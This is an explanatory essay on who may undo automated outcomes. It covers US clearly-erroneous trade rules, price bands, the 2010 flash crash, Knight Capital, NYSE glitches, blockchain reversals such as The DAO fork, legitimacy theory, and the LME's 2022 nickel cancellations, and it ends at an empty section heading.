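# Who may undo what an automated system has done: trade cancellations, blockchain interventions and AI agents

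## What it means to undo an automated outcome

Automated systems match trades on exchanges, move money between banks and carry out agreements that people have written as software. AI agents, which act through software tools with little or no human approval of each step, increasingly do such work too. Some of these actions turn out to be mistakes, thefts or accidents, and then somebody asks for a reversal. A reversal is any later act that removes or offsets the effect of an automated system's completed action. People fight over reversals because undoing one person's loss tends to create a loss for someone else.

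Suppose Ana's trading program misplaces a decimal point and sells a $40 share for $4. Ben buys it and immediately resells it to Cleo for $40. An hour later, when the share is trading at $46, Ana notices the error and asks the exchange to cancel her sale to Ben.

If the exchange cancels only Ana's sale, she gets her share back and Ben gets his $4 back. But Ben has already sold the share to Cleo for $40, so he has to buy another for $46 to return to Ana, and he ends the day $6 worse off than if he had never traded. If the exchange cancels both sales, Ben comes out even, but Cleo loses a share she bought at full price, along with its $6 gain. The exchange could also let both sales stand and make Ben pay Ana the missing $36, but Ana would then have $40 instead of a share worth $46. Under each of these remedies, someone is $6 worse off because the price rose from $40 to $46. If the exchange does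 nothing, Ben keeps a $36 windfall.

Ben has the weakest claim to sympathy, since anyone could see that a price of $4 was wrong, although he may be a program that buys whatever is cheap without checking. Cleo has a stronger claim because she is a third party, someone who took no part in the disputed action but relied on its result. She may already have promised the share to somebody else. The longer Ana takes to complain, the more third parties will have relied on the trade.

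### From order to final settlement

On a real exchange, Ana and Ben would each send an order to the exchange rather than deal with each other directly. An order is an instruction to buy or sell a stated quantity, usually with a limit on the price. The exchange's central program, the matching engine, pairs compatible orders, typically taking the best price first and, among equal prices, the earliest order. Once two orders are paired, the trade exists as an obligation, but neither the share nor the money has moved.

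The trade then passes to a clearing house, which works out what each member owes. Many clearing houses also act as a central counterparty, which CPMI, an international committee of central banks, describes in *A glossary of terms used in payments and settlement systems* as "the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer". Ana's contract with Ben becomes two contracts, one between each of them and the clearing house. The clearing house now loses money if either of them fails to pay, so it collects margin, which is collateral against price changes and defaults, and asks for more when prices move. A freak price can therefore force people who had no part in Ana's trade to find cash within hours.

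Settlement, the handover of the share and the money, may happen a day or more after the trade. CPMI defines final settlement as an "irrevocable and unconditional transfer" and adds that the law determines when it happens. Before then, a transfer may be provisional, with one party keeping a right to revoke it. So when an exchange cancels Ana's trade the same afternoon (a "trade bust"), the trade has probably not legally settled, but Cleo has already relied on it. In a broader sense, a transaction is final once people treat it as settled and others may rely on it, which can happen well before it is legally final.

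The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Standards for Central Counterparties* (2012) illustrate why markets want finality. They require final settlement by the end of the day on which it falls due, because a member may default overnight and leave the others short of money. Those handling a default also need to know quickly what the failed member owns and owes. The standards also call for a cut-off after which no member may revoke an accepted instruction on its own, and for the clearing house to define any exceptions in advance.

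Netting, the offsetting of debts so that members pay only the difference, makes transactions even more dependent on one another. If bank A owes B $100, B owes C $100 and C owes A $90, a single payment of $10 from A to C settles everything, and B pays nothing. But if A's payment to B is then cancelled on the ground that A's software sent it by mistake, B owes C $100 that it had no reason to keep ready.

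EU law has protected such arrangements since 1998. Once a transfer order has entered a designated system, it holds even if a participant goes bankrupt. Member states differ on when an order becomes irrevocable, and the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) on settlement finality would replace their separate rules with common ones. Under the proposal, people could still claim recovery or restitution, including after fraud or technical error, as long as the claim does not unwind the netting or revoke the order inside the system. Bank A could sue B for the $100 it sent by mistake, but the original payment would stand.

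### Transfers on a blockchain

A blockchain is a shared ledger that records who holds which assets, with copies kept on many computers. An owner moves assets by signing a transaction with a private key, which is a secret number. The network accepts any transaction signed with the key, even if a thief signed it. Validators operate the computers that check and order transactions. A smart contract is a program stored on the blockchain that moves assets when its conditions are met. It can hold large sums with no person in charge of each payment.

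Bridges and layer-2 networks also affect how far a reversal can reach. A bridge connects two blockchains, usually by locking an asset on one and issuing a matching claim on the other. Once a thief has moved stolen assets across a bridge, the validators of the first chain may have nothing left to seize. A layer-2 network makes transactions cheaper and faster by handling them separately and recording the results on a main chain. Some layer-2 builders have kept the power to change the code in an emergency, so a small group can act there when the main chain's users could not.

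In a 2016 essay, Vice contrasted blockchains with ordinary finance, where intermediaries can reverse an illegitimate transaction on their own. On a blockchain, a completed transaction is in theory irreversible unless all the active computers on the network agree otherwise. Finality therefore depends on which software the operators choose to run, whereas a clearing house can rely on a statute. The European Commission's proposal does not set when a transaction on such a ledger becomes final, and would have the EU's securities and banking authorities work out the rules.

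### The means of reversal

The table lists several tools for undoing an outcome, from least to most intrusive. A tool is more intrusive if it disturbs more of what others have already relied on.

| Means | What happens | Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Somebody pays the loser and every transaction stands | The firm that wrote Ana's faulty program pays her $36 |
| Price adjustment | The trade stands at a corrected price | Ben pays Ana a further $36 |
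| Compensating action | A new action offsets the earlier one and leaves the record of it in place | Ben buys another share and sells it to Ana for $4 |
| Freeze | Somebody blocks the asset without yet deciding who owns it | Cleo's broker stops her from selling the share |
| Cancellation | The operator treats a chosen transaction as void | The exchange strikes out Ana's sale, and perhaps Ben's as well |
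| Rollback | The operator restores the whole system to an earlier state | The exchange erases every trade since the mistake, including those of strangers |

The table's order is approximate, since a freeze can be anything from a nuisance, if it lasts a day, to effective confiscation, if it never ends. Compensation requires someone to pay, and after a large theft there may be nobody who is both responsible and solvent. A compensating action requires someone who still has the asset or can buy its equivalent, and whom the victim can persuade or force to hand it over. Because of these limits, people tend to turn to the options at the bottom of the table, which burden those who had no part in the matter.

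Undoing an outcome works differently on a blockchain. Vice described two options that Ethereum's developers considered. Operators could freeze the assets by updating their software to ignore every transaction from an attacker's account. This does not need everyone's agreement. Or they could edit the ledger to restore the old balances, which requires a hard fork, a change to a blockchain's rules that splits the chain unless all participants adopt it. Restoring selected balances is still much narrower than a rollback, which would also undo unrelated payments.

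### Three senses of legitimacy

Being able to reverse a transaction does not give someone the right to do so. People who call a reversal "illegitimate" may mean different things. *Legitimacy and the Constitution* (Fallon, 2005) distinguishes legal, moral and sociological legitimacy. Cancelling Ana's trade is legally legitimate if the exchange's rules and the surrounding law allow it, morally legitimate if the exchange has good enough reasons, and sociologically legitimate if traders accept the decision. *Considering Legitimacy* (Metzger, 2020) similarly uses "sociological legitimacy" for public acceptance of the US Supreme Court's authority.

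An action can easily have one of these kinds of legitimacy without another. For example, an exchange may act within its rules and still enrage its members, and a blockchain's users may accept a change that no law authorised. Acceptance also differs from the others because an observer can report it without sharing it, a point that the essay *Originalism and Legitimacy* makes about Fallon's scheme. Calling a cancellation morally legitimate endorses it, while saying that most traders went along with it only describes the traders, some of whom may have had nowhere else to trade.

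The political scientist Fritz Scharpf devised a measure for governments that is also useful for judging how much justification a reversal needs. In *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, Scharpf (2003) describes legitimacy as giving people a reason to comply with decisions that hurt them, even when they could easily avoid the penalty. A policy needs little legitimacy if it helps some people and harms nobody, but a great deal if it seriously interferes with life, liberty or property. Nearly every reversal takes property from someone, as Ana's $6 shows, so reversals need a great deal of justification.

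Scharpf finds two main sources of legitimacy in modern democracies. Decisions have input legitimacy when they respond to what the governed want, as expressed through participation, and output legitimacy when they solve the common problems of the governed. A majority can bind a minority only within a real political community, and Scharpf warns that not every group of people is one. It is far from clear that the holders of a digital coin are, especially when wealthier holders get more votes and Cleo gets none. Output legitimacy is also hard to achieve, because the safeguards that stop rulers from abusing power slow them down. Five people who can change a network's code within an hour may save a great deal of money, but hardly anyone took part in their decision. Scharpf denies that strength in one kind of legitimacy fully makes up for weakness in the other.

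Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, adds throughput, meaning the accountability, transparency and openness of the process between participation and result. Cleo might accept losing her share if she knew who had decided, heard the reasons and could appeal, but she has much less reason to accept it if all she gets is an unexplained message from her broker.

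### Fuller and rules made afterwards

A further objection is that people cannot guide their conduct by a rule that does not exist yet, and a ruler who makes rules retroactively leaves them unsure of their rights. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller told the story of Rex, an inept king who fails to make law in eight ways. *Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008) lists the abuse of retroactive legislation among them. Ius & Iustitium's *The Moral Rule Against Retroactivity* (2021) cites Fuller's example of the German law of 1934 that approved the murders of the Night of the Long Knives after Hitler had ordered them. It also traces the objection back to Roman law and quotes Hobbes's view that punishment under a later law is "an act of hostility".

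Fuller thought retroactive rules were sometimes acceptable. When things have gone badly, he wrote, "we sometimes have to stop and turn about to pick up the pieces". The Australian Law Reform Commission (2016) quotes that passage and finds that retroactive civil rules need much less justification than criminal ones. It lists some accepted uses of backdating, such as restoring an understanding of the law that a court ruling had upset, or applying a tax from the day the government announced it. The commission considers restoring an earlier understanding more acceptable if it was widely shared and uncontested. It also notes that new rules for the future disappoint expectations too, so disappointed expectations alone don't make a retroactive rule wrong.

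Every reversal is retroactive, but the power to reverse can be written into the rules before the event, which makes it a reserved power. For example, the published rules of US stock exchanges let them cancel trades at prices far from a reference price. If Ana's exchange has such a rule, Ben could have read it before he bought. If the exchange invents the power after the trade, Ben loses under a rule that did not exist when he bought, and Fuller's objection fully applies.

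Many real powers fall in between. If a clause lets an operator act "in the interest of an orderly market", traders know that the operator may act but very little about when. Two other failures on Fuller's list fit this case better than retroactivity does: deciding every issue ad hoc, and announcing one rule while administering another. An operator who advertises irreversible transactions and then reverses one commits the second failure, even with a good reason.

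### "Code is law"

Some people hold that nobody should have the power to reverse an automated outcome, a view often summed up as "code is law". The phrase comes from the law professor Lawrence Lessig, who meant something else by it. In *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, Lessig (2000) argued that software regulates behaviour much as statutes do. The internet's basic protocols, for example, carry data without identifying the sender or the content, which makes it hard for governments to control speech online. The design has this effect even though no legislature decided on it.

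But Lessig insisted that designs can change. An identity system can confirm only that a visitor is over 18, or it can also reveal their name and address. "People choose how the code does these things", he wrote. He saw the power of code as a reason for people to help decide what it does, and he wanted the public to examine software as critically as it examines Acts of Congress.

Myers's *“Code Is Law” Shall Be The Whole Of The Law* describes how "code is law" became an early slogan among users of Ethereum, a blockchain built to run smart contracts, and how it changed from a description into a norm. Under that norm, whatever the code permits is valid, and programmers whose program does something they never intended should write a better one next time. An exploit, the use of a flaw in a system's code or set-up to take assets in a way its makers did not intend, would then be legitimate. Vice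 reported that some Ethereum users held this view and thought that taking the assets back would be stealing from the attacker.

One reason for this position is that strangers can deal with each other through a smart contract partly because nobody can interfere with it, and anyone with the power to rescue a victim could also use that power to rob or favour someone. Fuller's argument lends the slogan some support too, because a program that everyone can read in advance is nearly the opposite of a retroactive rule. But Fuller also counted the failure to make rules understandable among Rex's mistakes, and few users can read the programs that hold their money. Vice added that a judge may depart from the wording of a law when it would defeat the law's purpose, whereas a program covers only the cases that its programmers foresaw.

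Myers raises a deeper objection, which is that a blockchain's users can replace the code it runs on. If whatever the code permits is valid, then a new version that returns the stolen assets is valid too, and the slogan supports both the exploit and its reversal. People have to choose which version to run, as Ethereum's users did in 2016 when they split over whether to undo an attack on an investment fund called The DAO. Myers expects the norm to gain strength as blockchain software matures and becomes harder to change, which means the slogan works best where reversal is impractical anyway. The objection does not show that intervention is wise. Users may still refuse every reversal as a matter of policy, but they then owe the victims a reason beyond the fact that the code allowed the exploit.

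### Five questions

The same five questions apply to any reversal, on an exchange or a blockchain or after an AI agent's mistake.

- Who decided? It may have been an exchange's staff, a judge, a majority of validators or a handful of engineers, and the body that announced the decision may not be the one that made it.
- On what authority did they act? A reserved power answers Fuller's objection far better than a power that somebody claimed after the event, though a vague reserved power answers it only in part.
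- On what grounds? Ana made her own mistake. The victim of a theft has a better case, and an operator who fears that the whole market will collapse is making an argument about neither of them.
- By what procedure? This covers how quickly the deciders acted, whether they had a stake in the result, whom they heard, what reasons they published and whether anyone could appeal.
- Who bore the loss? The answer has to include people like Cleo, and also whoever ends up with the $6.

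## Cancelling erroneous trades on US stock exchanges

US stock exchanges reserve the power to cancel "clearly erroneous" trades, those priced too far from a reference price, under rules they file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Until 2010 the rules left the exchanges largely free to decide what counted as too far. They gave up most of that freedom after the flash crash of May 6, 2010, and have since come to rely more on blocking bad trades than on cancelling them.

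### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

Share prices were already falling on May 6, 2010 when a fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The fall then spread from futures to individual shares. This account comes from a September 2010 report by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the futures regulator.

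Many firms' systems automatically stopped trading as prices swung sharply. TraderPlanet reprints the staff's explanation that one firm's withdrawal may do little harm, but a liquidity crisis can follow if many withdraw together. In some stocks, the only orders left were stub quotes from market makers, firms that undertake to offer both a buying and a selling price all day. Compliance Week explains that a stub quote technically meets this duty, but at a price so low or so high that the firm does not expect to trade. Orders to sell at any price now reached bids of a cent. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, had been trading at around $40 but briefly sold for one cent. Most prices recovered within minutes.

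The exchanges then agreed to cancel trades at prices 60% or more away from those just before the plunge. According to Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments*, they cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 securities. If a share had stood at $40 before the plunge, a sale at $16.00 was cancelled, but a sale at $16.01 stood and left the seller with a loss of $23.99.

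The exchanges had acted within their rules. As the SEC (2010) explained when it approved new ones, the old rules set minimum thresholds of between 3% and 10% in regular hours and let the exchanges choose any higher figure. Traders could know in advance that a cancellation was possible, but they could not have predicted the 60% threshold from the rules. The exchanges chose that figure, which determined who won and who lost, after the trades had taken place. The SEC found the process unclear to market participants and thought it had added to the confusion. BATS, one of the exchanges, told the SEC that choosing the percentage had delayed the announcement of which trades would be cancelled.

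This uncertainty can make a crash worse. Suppose a trader sees a $40 share trading at $20 and thinks it is a bargain. Buying it would help stop the fall, but if the exchange cancels the purchase after the trader has resold the share, the trader may have to replace it at a much higher price, so staying out is safer. The regulators' staff interviewed traders after the crash and concluded that doubt about which trades will stand can reduce firms' willingness to trade, according to TraderPlanet's extracts from their report.

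### The rules of September 2010

The SEC approved the replacement rules on September 10, 2010, at first as a trial. Under them, an exchange official first finds the reference price, normally the price of the last trade on any US market before the disputed one. The official then calculates the percentage difference between the disputed price and the reference price. If it equals or exceeds a fixed threshold, the trade counts as clearly erroneous.

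| Trades under review | Regular hours (9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m.) | Other hours |
|---|---|---|
| Share price up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Over $25 and up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Over $50 | 3% | 6% |
| 5 to 19 stocks affected within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| 20 or more stocks affected within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

Events that affect many stocks have their own thresholds, and the one for the largest events is much higher. *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, the matching rule from FINRA, which oversees US brokers and off-exchange trades, explains that the market may need "immediate finality" when so many trades are involved. For events involving 20 or more stocks, the exchanges jointly choose a moment before the disputed trades and take their reference prices from it, so that they all cancel the same trades.

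The new rules also dealt with the circuit breakers that the SEC approved in June 2010, which paused trading in an S&P 500 stock if it moved 10% within five minutes. Some trades could still execute before every market stopped. For those, the reference price was the price that triggered the pause. If a $40 share fell to $36 and triggered a pause, the 5% threshold ran from $36, so a trade had to be at $34.20 or lower before an exchange would cancel it. An industry association complained that this roughly doubled how far a price could move. The SEC replied that cancelling a trade was an extreme step, suited to prices at which the parties "should have been on notice" of a possible error. On this view, cancellation depends on what the other side could see, largely regardless of how the mistake happened.

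Under Nasdaq's *11890. Clearly Erroneous Transactions* (2022), a member firm has 30 minutes from the trade to complain in writing. Nasdaq generally decides within another 30 minutes, and at the latest by the next day's opening. Each side can ask to see the other's written evidence. A firm pays $250 for each failed complaint after its first two in a month.

The losing side can usually appeal, but FINRA does not allow appeals of decisions made jointly with exchanges. Joint decisions keep the markets consistent by preventing one exchange from cancelling a trader's purchase while another upholds the matching sale. They are also likely to affect the most people, so traders cannot appeal the decisions in which a mistake would do the most damage.

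The exchanges lost most of their old discretion. They could no longer raise the threshold during a large event, and the rules no longer let them depart from the thresholds in "extraordinary market conditions or other circumstances". They could still do so when their own systems broke down, but the rules now expressly excluded breakdowns at trading firms.

### A $40 share under the rules

In the example from the previous section, Ana's program sold a $40 share to Ben for $4. That price is 90% below the reference price, which exceeds the 5% threshold, so the exchange cancels the sale if Ana complains in time.

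Suppose Ana's program makes a smaller mistake and sells 10,000 shares slightly too cheaply. At $38.00 each, exactly 5% below $40, the exchange cancels the sale. At $38.01, the sale stands and Ana loses $19,900. The exchange likewise cancels a purchase at $42.00 but not one at $41.99. If the same fault hits four other stocks within five minutes, the exchange cancels her sale only at $36 or below, and if it hits nineteen others, only at $28 or below.

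No principle explains why a trade at $38.00 counts as an error and one at $38.01 does not. The boundaries between price groups have the same problem, since a $25.00 share can fall 10% before the exchange will step in, but a $25.01 share only 5%. The Investment Company Institute, which represents investment funds, warned in 2010 that someone might cause an erroneous trade in one extra stock to push an event into the 30% group. The SEC promised to pursue manipulation and to watch for distortions during the trial.

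Under a vaguer rule, officials would still have to decide which trades to cancel, and traders would learn the limit only after exceeding it. With a fixed threshold, Ben knows within a second of buying whether he is likely to keep the share, and an official has little room to favour a friend. Some nearly identical cases end differently, but losing some fairness near the threshold seems worth the predictability when someone must decide within half an hour, often with large sums at stake.

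Even so, the exchanges could not remove judgement completely. Ben resold his share to Cleo for $40, a normal price, but the last trade before hers was Ana's at $4. Applied mechanically, the rule would make Cleo's purchase look far overpriced. Once an official sets Ana's price aside, Cleo's purchase stands, Ana's sale is cancelled, and Ben bears the $6 loss. BlackRock, a large fund manager, objected in 2010 that leaving exchanges free to pick a different reference price could defeat the purpose of the reform. BATS replied that it needed some of that freedom for when the last sale would be misleading.

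### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, one of the largest US share-trading firms, asked the SEC in the 2010 debate for an approach based on principles instead of numerical thresholds. It also asked for exchanges to correct bad prices without cancelling trades. Two years later, Knight itself could have benefited if the exchanges had kept more discretion.

On August 1, 2012, Knight introduced new software for handling customers' orders. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had copied it to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held an old, unused function, and the new orders switched it on. That function kept sending orders to the market because it could not detect when it had bought or sold enough. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. While processing 212 customer orders, the faulty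 server produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with billions of dollars in unintended stock positions and lost over $460 million.

Most of the trades stood. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) cancelled trades in only six stocks, at prices 30% or more from the opening price. The clause on exchange malfunctions did not apply because the fault was Knight's own, and the event affected so many stocks that it fell into the group with the highest threshold. According to the SEC's order, 37 of the stocks moved by more than 10% in price while Knight accounted for over half the trading. If the fault had affected only a dozen stocks, the 10% threshold would have applied and Knight could have had more of its trades in each stock cancelled.

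Knight's shareholders bore most of the loss. A group of investors put in $400 million to rescue the firm in return for a large stake, and Knight merged with a rival the following year. The people on the other side of the trades kept their gains. Many had traded at prices only a few per cent from normal and could not have known that a broken program was placing the orders.

The argument for letting such losses stand is that cancelling trades creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the cost. A firm that can have its mistakes cancelled will spend less on testing its software. The cost of each mistake then passes to those who traded in good faith and to the exchange that has to sort it out. Knight also profited from speed and automation in ordinary times, so it is hard to see why others should have borne the risks.

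It is less clear how much cancellation affects a firm's behaviour. Knight had a strong reason to be careful, as the error nearly destroyed it, but it still neglected to check the eighth server. Regulators used rules as well as the threat of losses to make firms careful. In November 2010 the SEC had adopted a rule requiring brokers to put risk controls on their access to the market, and Bloomberg Law lists erroneous orders among the main reasons for it. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking that rule.

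The thresholds also create strange incentives, nearly the reverse of what would reward careful programming. A firm whose program sells a $40 share for $4 can have the trade cancelled, but a firm whose program sells it for $38.50 cannot, although the first program is much worse. This makes sense only because the rules aim to protect the market from absurd prices and to deny windfalls to people like Ben, who could see that something was wrong.

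### Price bands

Several firms told the SEC in 2010 that exchanges should prevent erroneous trades. One of them, the trading firm GETCO, predicted that limits on how far a price could move would "virtually eliminate" such trades. The exchanges began introducing such limits in 2013, in a system called Limit Up-Limit Down.

The system sets a band around each stock's average price over the previous five minutes and updates it as that average moves. For most of the trading day, the band extends 5% above and below the average for large companies' shares priced above $3, and 10% for most other shares above that price. Exchanges may not carry out a trade outside the band. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the stock pauses trading in it. If Ana's $40 share had been in a large company, her program could not have sold it for less than $38, so Ben would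 not have had his windfall and Cleo would not have stood to lose anything.

For some years the price bands and the cancellation rules sometimes conflicted. A large company's share at $60 had a band reaching down to $57, but its cancellation threshold was 3%, or $58.20. A trade at $58 was therefore within the band but could still be cancelled. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Cboe BZX Exchange, Inc.; Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2022) ended most of this conflict. From October 2022, trades inside the bands during regular hours stand, with a few exceptions. The trial rules of 2010 also became permanent.

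One exception covers trades to which the bands do not apply, including those in some unusual securities and those in the opening auction, which sets the first price of the day. Another covers trades that go through outside the bands because of an exchange's own fault. Exchanges can also step in when the reference price is wrong. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Chicago, Inc.; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2022) gives the example of a company that merges every ten of its shares into one, so a $5 share should become a $50 share. If the first trade mistakenly takes place at $5, the system sets a band from $4.50 to $5.50, which excludes the correct price. An official can then use $50 as the reference price and cancel the trades made around $5.

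The NYSE Chicago filing calls the bands "superior protection" because they act before the trade. The exchanges are judging a system they run, but the basic reasoning is sound, since nobody can have relied on a trade that never took place. But on August 24, 2015, a day of sharp falls, the bands set off more than 1,200 pauses, and investors with good reasons to sell had to wait. The bands would not have saved Knight either, because its program did much of its damage through a huge number of trades at fairly ordinary prices. A band follows the market, so a price can also move a long way in a series of permitted steps. Under the present rules, all of those trades would be final.

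### Two failures at the NYSE

The bands also depend on software. On January 24, 2023, an employee's error with the NYSE's backup system caused the exchange's computers to treat the day's opening auctions as already completed. Many stocks, including those of some very large companies, began trading without an auction. The auction price normally provides the first reference price for the bands, so the main protection was missing when prices were swinging most. The exchange cancelled more than 4,000 trades in about 250 stocks.

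Cancellation returned the shares and the money but did not cover all losses. An investor who had bought at a bad price and quickly resold could be left owing shares, and one whose trade narrowly missed the threshold got nothing. The NYSE's Rule 18 allows member firms to claim for certain losses caused by failures of its systems. The firms' customers have no such right and depend on their broker to claim and pass the money on.

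On June 3, 2024, a fault in the system that publishes the price bands for NYSE-listed stocks disrupted trading in dozens of them. Class A shares of Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's investment company, had closed at about $627,000 on the previous trading day and appeared at $185.10. The NYSE cancelled all trades in these shares made between 9:50 and 9:51 a.m. at or below $603,718.30, and did not allow appeals. That cutoff is exactly 3% below $622,390, which matches the ordinary threshold for cancelling trades in a share priced above $50.

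Those who had bought at $185.10 lost a windfall they could hardly have expected to keep, but some customers of Interactive Brokers, a large online broker, did worse. The broker said in a company filing that they had seen the false price during the pause and placed orders to buy at whatever price the market offered. When trading resumed, the price jumped, and some of them paid as much as $741,971 a share. The exchanges refused Interactive Brokers' request to cancel these purchases. The broker took over many of the trades, at a cost of about $48 million, and the NYSE rejected its claim for compensation.

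There was a case for the refusal, since the customers had asked to buy at any price and the sellers had done nothing wrong. But the exchange cancelled only the trades at the false low price, although the same fault had misled both groups of buyers. A private company then covered much of the remaining losses, apparently to keep its customers happy.

These cases also show a conflict of interest. An exchange whose own systems have failed decides both which trades to cancel and whether to accept claims against itself. The numerical thresholds limit how far it can favour itself when cancelling trades, but they don't apply to its decisions on claims. A trading firm in Knight's position has to bear the losses from its mistake, whereas an exchange can reverse much of the effect of its own. This difference is defensible insofar as it protects the exchange's users, who did not cause the fault. It would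 be easier to defend if the exchange also had to compensate for losses that remain after cancellation.

### Adjusting the price instead

Cancellation can also lose money for traders who hedge, meaning they offset one position with another. Suppose a firm buys 1,000 shares at $37 when the normal price is $40, and immediately sells $40,000 of an index fund to protect itself against a general fall. If the exchange then cancels the purchase, the firm is left with only its bet against the market. It loses $2,000 if the market rises by 5% before it can react.

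Four firms, including Knight, raised this problem with the SEC in 2010. They wanted exchanges to correct the price of such trades and let them stand. If the exchange in this example raised the price to $38, the firm would pay $1,000 more but keep both halves of its position. GETCO added that traders who do not know which of their positions are real may stop trading or hedge in a panic, which makes a volatile market worse.

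Futures exchanges have long used this method. CME Group, the largest US operator, publishes a range around the market price for each product, and trades inside it always stand. If a trade falls outside the range, Rule 588 lets staff either move its price to the edge of the range or cancel it. The firm responsible for the faulty order may have to pay the out-of-pocket losses of others whose trades the exchange changed. This answers the moral hazard argument better than anything in the stock exchanges' rules, because the firm escapes an absurd price but may still have to pay for some of the harm. The London Metal Exchange, by contrast, cancelled a morning's nickel trades outright in 2022.

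An old notice on FINRA's website describes how Nasdaq officials could "nullify or modify" a clearly erroneous trade. Adjusting the price of a trade, rather than cancelling it, can leave people with terms they never agreed to. A buyer who set a limit of $37 may have to pay $38, and a firm that sold by mistake has still sold, though at a better price. Adjustment works best for professional traders who care mainly about keeping their positions balanced. A small investor who bought something by accident would usually rather have the money back.

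The SEC did not require adjustment in 2010, and the later reforms took a different idea from the futures markets. Newedge, a brokerage firm, had proposed "no-bust" zones, price ranges within which a trade would always stand. The 2022 rule makes the price bands work much like these zones, so a hedged trader who buys at a price inside the band can now be nearly certain of keeping the purchase.

### The rules in 2026

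The 2022 system still applies during the day. TXSE's *Clearly Erroneous Execution Rules* (2026), a notice from the new Texas Stock Exchange, confirms that trades inside the bands stand except in the listed circumstances, and that the rule matches those of the other US stock exchanges. The rule for off-exchange trades is slightly more generous. FINRA will cancel a trade outside the bands that resulted from a member firm's own technical fault, if the firm certifies that the fault was genuine.

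The main change in 2026 is that exchanges are opening overnight. ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) reported that on December 6 Nasdaq, the NYSE's Arca exchange and others would begin trading from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., mostly to serve investors overseas. Private venues already offered overnight trading, but it made up only 0.8% of US share trading in the second quarter of 2026. With so few buyers and sellers, one mistaken order can move a price a long way.

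The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) therefore provides for overnight price bands from the same date. The bands stay fixed all night. The lower limit is 20% below the official close or the last sale as of 7:45 p.m., whichever is lower, and the upper limit is 20% above whichever is higher. If a share closes at $40 and last trades at $42, it can trade overnight between $32 and $50.40. For shares that closed at $1 or more, the bands must also allow a movement of at least $3 either way. This makes them very loose for cheap stocks, as a $5 share can trade anywhere from $2 to $8.

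Trading in a stock does not pause automatically when the stock reaches its price limit at night. The exchange that lists the stock may halt trading, and the halt then lasts until the overnight session ends. In Nasdaq's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026), the exchanges accept that the price bands may keep some prices from adjusting to news, but they consider that protection in a thin market justifies this. They plan to collect data and then propose bands that move with the market, as the daytime ones do.

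Nasdaq is adding its own protections for night trading. It accepts only orders with a stated price limit, and it rejects those priced too far beyond the best current quote, normally by more than 10% or 50 cents, whichever is greater. This helps catch misplaced decimal points as long as the best quote is reasonable, which is less certain at night than during the day.

Cancellation also matters more at night. Nasdaq has kept its clearly erroneous rules for the longer trading day, but the rule that protects trades inside the price bands from cancellation applies only in regular hours. Outside regular hours, the cancellation threshold for a $40 share is 10% below that price, at $36, while the overnight band may reach down to $32. A sale at $34 is therefore permitted when it happens but open to cancellation afterwards, a conflict that the 2022 reform removed from the daytime market. Unless the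 exchanges change the deadline, a member firm will still have only 30 minutes to complain, and many of the American investors with orders waiting in the market will be asleep.

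## The London Metal Exchange's cancelled nickel trades

On March 8, 2022, the London Metal Exchange (LME), the world's main market for industrial metals, cancelled about $12 billion of nickel trades. Buyers and sellers had intended to trade at the prices they agreed, and no machine had malfunctioned. The LME cancelled the trades because it judged the market "disorderly" and feared that several of its members would be unable to pay what they owed. US stock exchanges have percentage thresholds for cancelling trades, but the LME relied on one broadly worded sentence in its rulebook. It took nearly three years of litigation to settle whether that sentence gave the LME enough authority.

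### March 7 and 8, 2022

Most nickel trading on the LME is in futures, which here are contracts to deliver the metal in three months at a price agreed today. A trader who expects the price to fall can sell futures and hope to buy them back later for less. This is a short position, and it loses more money the further the price rises. By early 2022, several companies had large short positions in nickel, according to the High Court's judgment in *Elliott Associates L.P. and other and Jane Street Global Trading* (Swift and Bright, 2023). The best known was Tsingshan, a Chinese metals group. In a review commissioned by the LME, the consultancy Oliver Wyman found that the holders of the ten largest positions had each divided theirs among five LME members on average. Three of the ten positions existed only in private deals off the exchange, so the LME could not see how much was at stake.

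Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised fears about the supply of nickel, and the price began to climb. Traders with short positions bought futures to limit their losses, which pushed the price up further and forced others to buy, a process known as a short squeeze. On Monday, March 7, nickel rose from just under $30,000 a tonne to close at $48,078. Oliver Wyman put the day's rise at 69%, nearly five times the next biggest daily move in 20 years. The LME's managers attributed the rise to the threat of sanctions and considered the market still orderly. A committee met that afternoon to discuss capping the price, but decided the idea needed more work.

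According to the *Final Notice* (2025) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's markets regulator, electronic trading reopened at 1 a.m. London time, supervised by a small team of junior staff in Hong Kong. At 4:49 a.m., with nickel at $60,000, the team switched off the automatic price bands, which kept rejecting trades. The price passed $70,000 at 5:44 and peaked at $101,365 at 6:08.

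The LME's chief executive, Matthew Chamberlain, woke at about 5:30 a.m. He looked at his phone and within about 20 minutes concluded that no news about nickel could explain the price and that the market had become disorderly. The LME suspended trading at 8:15. At 9:00 he met at least 24 colleagues remotely for 52 minutes to decide what to do about the trades already made, and nobody took formal notes. At 12:05 p.m. the LME announced that it was cancelling every nickel trade made since midnight. The FCA values those trades at $13.4 billion, somewhat more than the High Court's figure.

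### Why the exchange feared defaults

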